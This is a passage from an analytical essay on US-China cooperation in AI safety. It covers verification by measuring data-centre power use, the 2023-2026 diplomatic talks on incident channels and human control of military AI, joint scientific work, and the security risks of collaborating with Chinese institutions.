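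A calibration experiment could also help one state estimate the size of another's training runs from a data centre's electricity use. At the speed assumed earlier, and at 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling, training the 70-billion-weight model would take about 6 gigawatt-hours. A data centre with chips three times as efficient could do three times as much training with the same electricity. Inspectors who did not know the chips' efficiency would have the same problem as the seismologists who did not know the Soviet rock. To learn how electricity use relates to the amount of training, each state could train a harmless model of agreed size while the other measured the power. This would reveal how efficient their chips were, which they might consider a secret.

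The ranking also averages over very different projects within each area. A joint test of whether models invent facts in Mandarin seems safer than a joint project on verification hardware for the newest chips, even though evaluations rank below verification. Bucknall and colleagues make the same point when they discuss the parts of each area, and they do not rule out work on infrastructure or evaluations.

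The ranking rests on the judgement of 22 researchers, who did not count leaks from past projects or measure how much capability a rival gained. Little public data exists for doing either. The researchers also did not weigh the four risks against one another or compare the benefits of each area. A government that cared most about keeping its data centres secret might rank protocols first, harmless evaluations second and verification last.

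The researchers also had some stake in the subject. They cite a meeting of Western and Chinese scientists in Venice as evidence of interest in verification. The meeting was part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which the Safe AI Forum organises. Two of the researchers work for the forum, and another, Yoshua Bengio, has helped to lead the series. Their argument does not depend on the meeting, but these ties mean that the meeting is not independent support for it.

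Protocols have the strongest case for ranking first because they are inherently low-risk. Verification should rank high only if the partners limit each tool to checking an agreed claim and can each build their own.

### American-Chinese talks

The leaders of the United States and China first discussed AI in November 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in California. Officials from both countries met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss it further. That November, the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues describe this as also keeping AI out of nuclear command systems, but the White House's published summary covered only the decision to use the weapons. An LLM could still summarise the warnings a president receives before making that decision, and a bad summary might seriously affect it.

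Talks resumed under Donald Trump, who visited Beijing in May 2026. He and Xi Jinping discussed AI only lightly, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, but they agreed to start a new round of safety talks. The first meeting took place in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

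Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments set up a regular dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's term. But the Chinese State Council's version of the agreement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it AI throughout.

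On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). But in September Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

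Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He first said "any military decisions" and then "major military actions", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The second phrase is much narrower, since armed forces make thousands of minor decisions a day. Neither government has explained how the promise will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

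EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements also did not identify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. A channel is useful only if someone answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

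Both governments had promised another round of the dialogue by the end of November, but it is unclear from public reports whether officials held one apart from the Shenzhen summit. The next chance for the leaders to talk is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

All of this is coordination rather than collaboration. The agenda is close to what Bucknall and colleagues call protocols. They recommend agreeing on what counts as an AI incident, and the channel still lacks an agreed definition. No published agreement provides for joint work on verification.

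The two sides also have different aims. The Chinese foreign ministry welcomes the dialogue but wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

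### Scientists and their papers

Scientists have cooperated far more than governments. American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, Americans' foreign co-authors have most often come from China since 2017, when it overtook Britain, although most American papers in the field have no foreign authors. The counts that Bucknall and colleagues use are incomplete after 2022, so they do not show whether recent tensions have reduced joint work.

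A paper with a Chinese co-author may have little to do with a Chinese institution's secrets. It can result from a doctoral student moving from Boston to Beijing, and almost all such research is published. In late 2024 the United States and China renewed their general science agreement but limited it to basic research, which leaves little room for official joint projects on advanced AI.

Company laboratories have had more influence on the technology itself. Microsoft opened a research centre in Beijing in 1998, and in 2015 a team there invented deep residual networks, which give information a shortcut past each layer of a neural network so that engineers can train networks with many more layers. Today's language models use such shortcuts. American companies gained as much from the invention as Chinese ones, but the cooperation clearly made AI more capable everywhere.

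Meetings of scientists sometimes make it easier for governments to cooperate later. In 1986, two years before the joint nuclear tests, an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences arranged for American seismologists to set up instruments near Semipalatinsk. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have a similar purpose. Participants have issued joint statements on AI risks and, in Venice in 2024, recommended research on verification. The statements show that leading scientists on both sides share some worries, but do not commit either government.

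### Is safety research with China too risky?

Opponents point first to the Chinese partners' links to the military and the state. China's policy of military-civil fusion encourages civilian laboratories to serve the armed forces. Seven universities, often called the "Seven Sons of National Defence", have especially close ties to the defence industry, and the United States restricts exports to some of them, including Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology. A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations and citizens to assist with intelligence work when asked. A professor in Beijing who sincerely wants to make AI safer may therefore still have to hand over the results of a joint project.

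Universities and companies can check a partner's name against sanctions lists and ask about military funding. These checks catch the obvious cases, but they do not show where a graduate student will work in five years or who will read the project's files. Bucknall and colleagues observe that checks designed when a field seemed harmless may be too weak once its military importance becomes clear.

Recent events have not encouraged trust between the United States and China. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that the State Department penalised three Chinese firms for supplying satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces. It also mentions a White House memo accusing Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" theft of American AI, which foreshadowed the September accusations about distillation. Bessent himself argues that the best defence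 against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay ahead.

The strongest reply is that refusing joint research keeps much less knowledge from the Chinese military than it seems to. In 2024, researchers at Chinese army institutes described a chatbot for military intelligence that they had built without a joint project, using Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Published safety research is just as easy to obtain. Refusing to collaborate mainly protects unpublished knowledge and practical skills, and a joint project could avoid sharing most of these if it were limited to protocols or to tools whose design is already public.

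Refusing to cooperate can also mean losing information about a rival. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials think safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably learn similar things about the United States, so the argument is stronger for the side that currently knows less. Which side that is may depend on the subject. American companies publish long reports on how their models misbehave, while people outside China know less about safety problems in Chinese military systems.

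The test ban treaty was not ratified for 16 years, mainly because neither side accepted the other's way of measuring. If Washington and Beijing ever want to limit AI, after a serious accident for example, they will need methods that both already trust. The expense of researching those methods is small compared with the risk of starting negotiations without them. But the research might produce tools for a treaty that nobody signs, and leaders could use a friendly research programme as a substitute for real limits.

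The case for refusing joint research is convincing for building models together, sharing computing clusters, and running tests that involve weapons or cyber attacks. It is much weaker for defining an AI incident together, or for designing a chip-counting method that each side then implements itself. Even there, an American laboratory should choose its Chinese partner on the assumption that the Chinese military will see everything the project produces. If the laboratory would be unwilling to publish the results, it should probably not do the work with a rival.
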